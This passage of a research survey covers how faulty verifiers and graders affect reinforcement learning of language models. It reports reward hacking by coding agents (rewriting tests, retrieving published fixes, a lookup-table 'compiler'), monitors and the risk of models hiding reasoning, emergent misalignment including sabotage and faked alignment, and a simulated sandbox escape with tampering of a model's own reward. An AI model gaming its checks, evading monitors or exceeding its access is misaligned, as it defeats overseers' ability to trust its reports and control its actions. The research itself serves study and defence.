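A lenient verifier harms training when it changes which rollouts score higher. If it is equally lenient to every rollout, subtracting the group's mean cancels the excess. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studies this in a setting where a program can compute the true reward exactly. In its tasks, rules allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain, and the model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. A program can check all 124,416 possible combinations of feature values and list every minimal set of features that settles the decision. The true reward combines precision and recall, so it falls if the model omits a relevant feature or cites an irrelevant one.

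Qwen3-4B was trained for 150 steps on this exact reward and on deliberately flawed versions of it. One lenient version checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It did not penalize unnecessary features, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one example citing eight features when three were enough. On 96 held-out cases, the lenient score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

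| Verifier used in training | True reward after training (0.731 before) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Are the cited features enough? | 0.667 and 0.639 | The model cited too many features |
| Is the allow-or-block decision right? | 0.714 | 137 of 150 steps gave no signal |
| Exact, with 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.678 and 0.648 | The verifier misread most explanations |
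| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | No harm |
| Exact, but with a model reading the explanation | 0.865 | No harm |

The fourth row's 15% error rate applies to each feature, so it isn't directly comparable to the similar rate at which Plesner and colleagues reported better results. With ten features, the verifier makes at least one mistake in about 80% of explanations.

Arunkumar and colleagues also audited the verifiers before training by measuring how often each preferred the worse of two explanations. The lenient verifier did so 21% of the time, and the one that checked only the decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. In a similar audit, the rate for the verifier with the model judge was 9%. This rate separated harmful verifiers from harmless ones better than their average error did.

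The result for the judge is narrower than it sounds. The model only identified which features the explanation cited, and a program compared them with the true causes, so the model never decided whether an explanation was good. The result also comes from only one training run.

In two further runs, Plesner and colleagues gave a model judge the harder task of reading each program and predicting whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when the tests actually ran. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one run and saw programs only from the policy it was training, so the results don't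 show which of the smaller judge's errors caused the decline.

The lenient verifier also did harm in a second implementation, but less. In the original setup, padding lowered true reward by about 0.22 compared with exact training. In ten further runs with different models and software, the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, and in three of the ten it was too small to distinguish from chance. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between the two implementations, but none accounted for it.

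### What reconciles the results

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. This explains much of the disagreement. A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors, but the policies trained by Egashira and colleagues could always produce the word "Certainly", which triggered a false pass. A false pass for answers of a certain length was harder to exploit because the models could not control their length precisely, and in most settings it only delayed learning.

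Whether a policy finds an error depends on what it already tends to do and on luck. When Egashira and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, it never wrote the word "python", and training went as it would have with a correct verifier. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained against a model judge collapsed in five of ten runs on competition mathematics, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A developer who tried only two runs would have had roughly a one in four chance of seeing no collapse.

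Some persistent errors fall between random noise and errors that a policy can systematically exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang that replaced correct reference answers with mistakes the model tended to make. A policy can't exploit these wrong references with one general trick, but each one rewards a mistake the policy is already likely to make. Scores fell by an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

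The ranking test identifies a problem that reachability misses. Training against a verifier that checks only whether the decision is right taught the model almost nothing, even though there was no trick to learn. The test also shows why some reachable errors are harmless. If a verifier overrates every explanation by the same amount, the policy gains nothing by changing its behavior.

The effects of model size and training length are harder to assess because few experiments vary them. Zhang's runs lasted 400 to 800 steps with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find general tricks that these missed. In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, the two scores separated only after about 250 steps, so a shorter run would have looked safe. More training can repair the damage from random errors if $t$ exceeds $f$ and no penalty constrains the policy. If the error is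 persistent, more training brings the policy closer to the plateau.

Some results don't fit the theory. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that flipped the rewards for a random selection of questions. With 40% of questions flipped, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although $t-f$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed time with a drift penalty and without clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about six points in a short test.

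These exceptions matter because the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in agent tasks. The SWE-Gym comparison of original and audited tasks comes closest, but it changed the tasks as well as the tests.

### Which error costs more

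Researchers disagree about whether false positives or false negatives are more harmful. Gupta and Joshi say that false positives do more damage at equal $t-f$, but the evidence they cite, from Rad and colleagues, is a single comparison. With $t-f$ at 0.3, the verifier that made only false negatives gave 16.0% accuracy, and the one that made only false positives gave 14.6%.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite, according to Arunkumar and colleagues. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, they added random errors of both kinds while training on GSM8K, and false negatives did more damage than false positives. Egashira and colleagues found that the effect differed between models. Rejecting half of the correct answers at random hurt OLMo more than accepting half of the wrong ones, but it hurt Qwen slightly less.

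For random errors, the advantage formula suggests that both sides can be right. Take a verifier with $t-f=0.3$. If it makes only false negatives, it passes a share $0.3p$ of all rollouts. If it makes only false positives, it fails a share $0.3(1-p)$. The two cases are mirror images, with successes and failures exchanged. The table gives the expected advantage of a correct rollout minus that of a wrong one, for groups of eight:

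| True success rate | False negatives only | False positives only |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 87% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

On tasks that the policy usually fails, false positives weaken the signal more than false negatives do, because they mix the few real successes with many false ones. The reverse is true on tasks that it usually solves, where false negatives mix the few real failures with many false ones. Rad and colleagues worked at success rates between 13% and 21%, where false negatives should do less harm according to the calculation. The models of Egashira and colleagues went from about 20% to more than 80%, so neither type of error should be clearly less harmful. The result of Mitsuhashi and colleagues also fits if the model they trained already solved most GSM8K problems.

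Rad and colleagues link their result to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite. According to them, the share of wrong answers falls faster near the end of training when the verifier makes no false negatives. This agrees with the last row of the table but not with an experiment that ended at about 16%.

Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their design can't show whether the two errors affect training differently. The false negatives in a group all occurred together, as did the false positives. When only one kind occurred, every rollout in the group got the same reward, so the group gave no training signal. Both errors therefore had the same effect on learning, and swapping the two rates changed nothing, as Plesner and colleagues point out.

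Persistent false positives and false negatives have less symmetrical effects than random ones. Training can push a policy toward outputs that the verifier consistently accepts by mistake, which is how the collapses above came about, and away from outputs that it consistently rejects by mistake. In the experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues, verifiers that overrated explanations did more damage than those that underrated them, for the same amount of misranking. The ratio was 2.3 in the original runs and 3.2 in the replication (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5).

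Persistent false negatives can still remove the training signal. If a checker for mathematics answers rejects unusual notation, it can give all eight answers in a group zero even though some are correct, and the model being trained learns nothing from that group. *TinyV* (2025) measures how many groups lose their signal this way by comparing a rule-based checker's rewards with a language model's labels. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the rejected answers in *TinyV*'s sample were correct. When a small model reviewed the rejections during training, the final score rose from 51.8 to 54.5. But because it reviews only rejections, it can only turn failures into passes, and nobody has reported how many wrong answers it lets through.

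The policy may also avoid a false negative in a way the developer doesn't want. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. The policy learns nothing from tasks where no change of wording or format can earn a pass, as when a verifier rejects every solution from one domain.

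## Reward hacking in large training runs and what models carry over from it

In Zhang's experiment with small models, training on leaky tests did not increase the share of false passes. Larger agents trained on real repositories have done worse. The most detailed figures come from *The Verification Horizon*, in which the Qwen team trained a version of its Qwen-Turbo model to repair software, using test results as the reward. The team had planted no weaknesses, and it had removed later commits from the repositories and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it.

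### Which behaviors went with passing

An automated review of Qwen-Turbo's rollouts looked for seven suspicious behaviors. Across all rollouts on the training tasks, 59.99% passed. The table gives percentages:

| Behavior | Share of rollouts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11 | 56.55 |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69 | 47.29 |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.25 | 41.47 |
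| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 |
| Writing a patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.78 | 56.39 |
| Retrieving the solution, such as the original pull request | 4.32 | 72.34 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03 | 61.69 |

Only the last two were associated with an above-average pass rate. The Qwen team concludes that its defenses had removed much of the benefit of the first five, but that agents that actively searched for the solution could still benefit. Rollouts that retrieved a solution accounted for about 5% of all passes.

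The pass rates don't show how much each shortcut helped, though, because agents may take shortcuts mostly on hard tasks. Suppose a shortcut passes 50% of the time on tasks where honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Its pass rate is below the overall average, but GRPO would still reinforce it, because GRPO compares each rollout only with others on the same task.

### The monitor and its results

The team then added a monitor to the training run. It logs each rollout's commands, network accesses, opened and edited files, and final patch, then checks them against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the merged fix on GitHub. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty on individual tokens reduces its reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads rollouts from the current policy, mainly ones that passed or triggered the monitor. The team adds any new shortcut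 that recurs to the list before training continues.

Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. Late in that run, the share of rollouts that passed without triggering the monitor fell sharply. The table compares the final models trained without and then with the monitor, in percent of all rollouts. The last column is the sum of the two before it:

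| Benchmark | Passed, not flagged ("clean") | Passed, flagged ("hacked") | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 → 64.98 | 41.35 → 0.70 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 → 66.33 | 23.76 → 0.84 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 → 50.27 | 20.61 → 0.13 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

Clean passes rose by 20 points on average, but total passes fell by almost 8. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor.

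The monitored model seems to have gained clean passes mainly by attempting more tasks without a shortcut, so the rise does not show that it was better at programming. The monitor flagged 37.76% of the unmonitored model's rollouts, none of which could count as clean. Among the unflagged rollouts, about 65% of the unmonitored model's passed, compared with 61% of the monitored model's. This comparison is rough because the flagged rollouts may have been on different kinds of tasks.

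The monitor that shaped the training also determines which passes count as "clean", so if the policy learned a shortcut that the monitor misses, those passes would count as clean. The drop in total passes is some evidence against this, because the total would probably have stayed near 69% if the model had replaced each flagged shortcut with an undetected one that worked as well. The monitor may also flag legitimate work, since programmers often read a project's history. A better test would compare the two models' ordinary pass rates, which don't depend on the monitor, on newly written tasks with no published fix.

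Penalizing suspicious rollouts can also teach a policy to hide what it is doing. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early example from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). A model with access to both the code and the tests first learned to rewrite grading scripts and override checking functions. Under stronger optimization pressure, it kept cheating, but its written reasoning no longer revealed its intentions. Qwen's monitor checks actions instead of stated intentions, so to evade it, a policy would have to find actions that match none of the monitor's patterns.

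### Larger programs leave more room between the tests

An agent writing a large new program may have no published fix to retrieve, but it can still pass the visible tests without making the program work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in existing agents, without training any. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, with one of about 110,000 lines.

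The agent receives a specification and visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests combine the features. In the database task, for instance, visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may require both in one query. The specification already calls for these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference between the two pass rates:

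$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the reference solution. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The trend fits individual runs loosely ($R^2$ = 0.21), so size alone doesn't predict the gap well for any particular task.

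In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The finished "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it had the higher visible score. A training reward equal to the share of visible tests passed would also have favored the table, while a reward based on the hidden tests would have favored the real compiler.

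Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. Exploits explain only a minority of the gap between visible and hidden test results, though the researchers call the whole gap reward hacking. A more typical failure was a database with separate code for each kind of query, which passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the parts did not share information. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would also expect if they simply struggled to build large systems. Khalifa and colleagues do not count a program as a hack just because it passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, since an ordinary mistake can have the same result. Whether a program is a hack or a mistake matters for judging the model's behavior, but both are false positives, and a reward based on visible tests would reinforce both.

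Showing the agent harder tests did not reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Anthropic's discarded training

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traces the habit to environments whose instructions did mention a reviewer. The model also kept earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these behaviors, changed the environments and resumed training.

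This was an ordinary production run, so it shows that a leading developer can lose several days of training to reward hacking. The model addressed a reader and padded its answers. Neither behavior exploited a test suite, and both are closer to how the agent in *Gaia2* influenced its judge. The case is therefore evidence more about rewards for what a model writes than about executable tests.

Anthropic's later audit covered a wider range of faults. By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. During that time, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It returned them to use only after repairs. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some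 of the automated monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer.

### Hacking that begins in the training data

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a hack that the policy tries at least occasionally. Khalifa and colleagues studied whether earlier training can introduce such a hack, using their deliberately vulnerable environment, Countdown-Code. The model must combine several given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can solve the problem, change the target or rewrite the test to always return "True".

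The model can edit the test, and the training reward depends on the test's final version. A separate program computes the true reward by checking the answer against the original problem, but training never uses this reward. A hack is a rollout that passes the editable test but fails the separate check.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO directly, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the editable test, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, and those examples passed too. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples were hacks.

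After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, however, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached 80% to 90%, and they exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Neither had learned to hack without the examples. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero even with them, so the effect depends on the model.

The examples also influenced how a model cheated. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to match an expression it could compute.

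To test whether reward hacking carried over to ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues gave three models problems from HumanEval, each with up to three visible tests. A model judge checked for solutions that copied test answers or returned fixed values. From before fine-tuning to after reinforcement learning, the share of solutions flagged among those that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. The judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

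The models had learned to rewrite tests in one setting, and they stored test answers in the other. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that a general tendency to exploit the reward had carried over. That is plausible, but both settings were short coding problems with visible tests, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

### Removing the habit

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning was the most effective remedy. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. The filtering requires a correct verifier, but only once, on a fixed set of examples.

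Telling the model not to change the tests also reduced hacking, but it lowered the model's real performance. With the stricter wording, the true reward fell to zero.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried a penalty $p$ for hacking. An honest solution earns 1, a hack earns $1-p$ and a failure earns 0. In Countdown-Code, a program can detect the hacks by checking whether the model changed anything in the two files besides its answer. The largest penalty they tried was 0.75, which still left a hack with more reward than an honest failure. Under GRPO, the effect depends on what else is in the group:

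| Group of eight | Penalty | Honest pass | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hacks, 5 failures | None | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 3 hacks, 5 failures | 0.75 | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 honest pass, 3 hacks, 4 failures | None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 honest pass, 3 hacks, 4 failures | 0.75 | +2.46 | +0.10 | −0.69 |

The penalty works only when the group contains an honest pass to compare with the hacks. Otherwise, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty by scaling the smaller reward back up. In the experiment, penalties kept hacking below 20% and let the true reward keep improving, probably because the model could often solve these problems honestly. On tasks the policy can't yet solve, a developer would have to give a hack no more reward than a failure.

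*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested another remedy in the same environment. Training on the test reward alone again led quickly to hacking. Adding a reward from a discriminator, a model that judges how closely an output resembles human demonstrations, kept hacking minimal and brought accuracy almost to the level reached with the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. But the discriminator is a learned model, so developers who allow only programs to set the reward could not use it.

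### From hacking tests to other misconduct

For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents used for earlier training. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's production coding environments where those tricks worked. As Khalifa and colleagues summarize the results, models that learned to cheat later pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings.

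The environments came from real training, but supplying the hacks made them easier to find than they would normally be. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model learns to hack, but not how often models learn to hack in ordinary training.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. They trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters, on programming contest problems and deliberately allowed three hacks. A submission could return an object that compares equal to everything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the recorded result to "passed".

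When the prompt described the hacks and asked for them not to be used, all four models learned to hack in most settings. When the information came only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In the four document-trained Olmo runs, the models behaved badly in 15% to 65% of trials in an evaluation about framing a colleague, but in no more than 15% in each of the other three evaluations. For the larger Olmo model, the average rate of bad behavior was clearly higher than after the same training with the hacks disabled. For the smaller model, the difference was less certain because the comparison model's behavior had also become slightly worse.

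In the replication, training the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models on documents about reward hacking increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning. The original study found no such increase. Some of the apparent effect of hacking in the replication may therefore come from these documents.

Golechha and colleagues also found that when the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model was stronger, the Olmo models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem and then submitted a hack. They also showed less misconduct in the evaluations. These results rest on a few runs, but they suggest that reading a model's reasoning could miss hacks that a check of the submitted files would catch.

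One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that it may use the loophole, so that the model will link cheating to that instruction and not do it elsewhere. The instruction is removed after training. In Countdown-Code, this nearly eliminated hacking once the instruction was gone, although it lowered the true reward early in training. Golechha and colleagues compared six versions of the prompt on the smaller Olmo model, including ones that allowed or forbade hacking. The model learned to hack with all six, and their effect on wider misconduct was less clear than in the original study.

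### Training on eighty hackable environments

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment in which it trained an Opus-sized model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems to complete its task. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Another language model simulated the results of these actions, so they harmed no real systems.

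Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much. The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that training in these environments caused the change. But a normal run would mix environments like these with many sound ones, and the experiment doesn't show how much hacking a run can contain before this behavior appears.

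Anthropic ran the experiment after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company has since identified four such incidents. It suspects that faulty training environments contributed, but does not consider them the only cause. The prompts in the first three incidents also incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access.

### Learning to follow the grader

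A model that has learned to exploit one test may know only that trick, or it may try to work out what any grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. In one example, a model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

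Such reasoning doesn't always appear in a model's text, so Højmark and colleagues measured the tendency by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that the user or developer preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the opposing authority and $f$ the style, the measure is

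$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Suppose the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%. The gap is then +60 points, which means the model mostly follows the grader. A model that followed the developer equally often would have a gap of −60, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. Comparing the two copies rules out the possibility that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

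Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities, included no safety training, and was not designed to encourage hacking. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gap between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The instilled beliefs also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

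To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had trained to hack. The gap on a coding-style test was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed much less for the other model, which was based on Kimi K2.5 and had picked up hacking less strongly.

The o3 results show that reward-seeking grew during one large run, but not which part of the training caused it. Højmark and colleagues did not compare executable rewards with model judges. They distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without reasoning about a grader, while a reward-seeking model may do every task properly as long as it believes that this earns the reward. On a task with an accurate verifier, a reward-seeking policy can submit the same work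 and receive the same score as one that aims to complete the task, so training on that task would not favor either.

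## Goals that tests cannot state, and ways to combine tests with judges

A developer can audit a verifier only against a goal that a program can check at least roughly. Suppose the instruction for the duration task also asks for readable code, and the agent submits this:

```python
def to_seconds(t):
    return sum(int(n) * 60 ** "smh".index(u)
               for n, u in __import__("re").findall(r"(\d+)([hms])", t))
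```

The function is correct for every valid duration, because a second, a minute and an hour are 60 to the power of 0, 1 and 2 seconds. More tests of valid durations would therefore not lower its reward, but many maintainers would still ask for a rewrite. The function also skips anything it doesn't recognize, so "1x30m" gives 1800 instead of an error, and the instruction doesn't specify which behavior the user wants.

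### Where tests run out

A program can count long lines or nested loops, but a policy can keep those counts low and still write code that is hard to maintain. *The Verification Horizon* points out that a workaround hiding a bug's symptom can pass the same tests as a repair that removes the cause. Training on those tests then reinforces both equally.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which could not revise their work after feedback. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four developers reviewed 296 contributions and rejected many of them for functional errors rather than style. Better tests could have caught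 some of those errors, but not working patches that were badly written.

Appearance is even harder to test, because a web page's code can run without errors while the layout is ugly and the animations stutter. Users who make vague requests often can't say what they want until they see a result that gets it wrong. The specification of a large program usually leaves its internal design open, and each possible design has its own corner cases, which no test suite written in advance can anticipate.

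### What training on programs alone leaves out

Without model judges, training is limited to what programs can check. According to the Qwen team, researchers rewrite tasks to suit a verifier, discard tasks that are hard to grade automatically, or grade only some aspects of the work. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) note in *Aletheia* that even for code, self-contained programs with tests are scarce, and that generating tests is difficult because assertions for open-ended tasks are hard to write.

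Training on a narrow set of tasks can also make a model worse at behavior those tasks don't require. None of the tasks in *Agent World Model* required a refusal, and a programmed format rule rewarded tool use. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on the hallucination questions of a function-calling benchmark. Wang and colleagues think the format rule probably caused the drop, although the scores of their smaller and larger models hardly changed.

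*The Verification Horizon* compares graders on three criteria. A reward is scalable if developers can produce it cheaply for a whole training run, faithful if it reflects what the user wants, and robust if it stays faithful when the policy optimizes against it. According to the Qwen team, tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the user's intent. Model judges are scalable and more faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but they can't grade millions of rollouts.

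Developers differ in which of these weaknesses they accept. Some use only programs to assign rewards, because a policy can't persuade a program, even though this narrows the range of tasks they can train on. They can still teach style at another stage, for instance from human-written examples. Others assign rewards with programs but use models to filter tasks, look for cheating or reject solutions that passed the tests. Still others use a model judge to assign rewards wherever adequate tests are missing, because they consider an imperfect reward for the whole goal better than an accurate reward for part of it.

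### Models that filter tasks and look for cheating

*CodeMidas* (2026) computes its training reward only by running generated tests, with no model judge, but uses models elsewhere in the pipeline. Before a task enters training, the pipeline uses adversarial attempts to find leaked answers and reviews of sample solutions to check the tests' verdicts. It then keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts.

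The Qwen team's filter is meant to catch tasks whose tests don't match their instructions. In one such task, the instruction reports that a physics library fails to load without an optional package, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations. A model reviews each task by exploring the repository, running commands and reading the tests, and the filter takes a majority vote over several such reviews. With worked examples and the reference patch, the filter had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 87.2% on tasks that people had labeled.

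If a good match counts as the positive result, as the label's name suggests, about a quarter of the tasks the filter approves still have mismatched tests. Without the reference patch, precision and recall were both 78.7%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 47 well-matched tasks, so the gain in recall amounts to four tasks. A filter this imprecise can improve a training set, but it can't replace running alternative solutions against the tests.

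Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tested how well model judges detect cheating. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. They compared model judges, which read the problem and the final program, with two other methods, a check for edited test files and a set of up to ten hidden tests per problem.

On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet model made no known errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Hidden tests were less reliable. They flagged genuine attempts that missed an edge case, and they passed three programs from Claude Code that used a heuristic instead of a general solution.

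This evidence is encouraging but limited. The submissions used to compare the judges contained only 12 reward hacks, and the published rates imply that about four were on problems with sound tests. Gabor and colleagues also didn't review every program that the judges cleared, so they may have missed some hacks. No policy was being trained against these judges, which is when the judges described earlier failed.

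The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Every judge made three or four errors on these problems, although most of GPT-5's were debatable. OpenAI's Codex agent stored the expected answers on four of the nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. Over-strict tests may therefore encourage cheating as well as reject correct work, since an agent sometimes cannot pass them honestly.

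### Giving a judge a veto

A developer can also reward a rollout only if it passes both the tests and a judge. The judge can then only withhold rewards from work that passed the tests. Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct work and 25% of wrong work, and the judge passes 90% and 20%. If their errors are independent, requiring both passes 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of correct work and 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of wrong work. The difference between these rates, which sets the strength of the training signal when errors are random, rises from 0.70 for either check alone to 0.805.

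The errors may not be independent. In the worst case, all the wrong work that the judge passes also passes the tests. The combination then passes 20% of wrong work and the difference falls to 0.655, below that of the tests alone. The last column of the table assumes that 10% of rollouts are correct:

| Who must approve | Correct work passed | Wrong work passed | Difference | Share of passes that are correct |
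|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 95% | 25% | 0.70 | 30% |
| Judge | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 33% |
| Both, independent errors | 85.5% | 5% | 0.805 | 66% |
| Both, shared errors on wrong work | 85.5% | 20% | 0.655 | 32% |

To find the break-even point, let $a$ be the share of the tests' false passes that the judge also passes. The difference is then

$$0.855-0.25a$$

which exceeds 0.70 as long as $a$ is below 0.62. Independence corresponds to $a=0.20$ and the worst case to $a=0.80$. A developer can measure $a$ by collecting wrong solutions that pass the tests and counting how many the judge accepts. The judge's error rate on ordinary wrong work doesn't reveal it. Zhou's panel of three judges shared more errors than independence would predict, but a judge and a test suite may share fewer, because only the tests run the code.

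Training can also raise $a$, because the only wrong rollouts that still earn a reward are those that fool both graders. The veto helps only where the tests check the same thing as the judge. In *Gaia2*, no program checked the content of the message, so fooling the judge was enough for a bad message to pass.

The developer can limit wrongful vetoes by requiring the judge to prove its rejections. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a judge of programming solutions that gets little reward for a correct rejection unless it also supplies a counterexample, which a program runs and validates. Because 85% of the training candidates were wrong, a judge rewarded only for its verdict could do well by rejecting nearly everything. That judge's reward rose while its accuracy on other problems stayed between 56% and 58%.

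If every veto needed a valid counterexample, correct work would pass as often as under the tests alone, so the veto would never weaken the signal. In the example, the difference would be 0.90 with independent errors and 0.75 in the worst case, if the judge could find a counterexample for every piece of wrong work it now rejects. But no input can prove that code is hard to read, so this method only improves judgments of behavior that a test could have covered.

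### Paying for web pages

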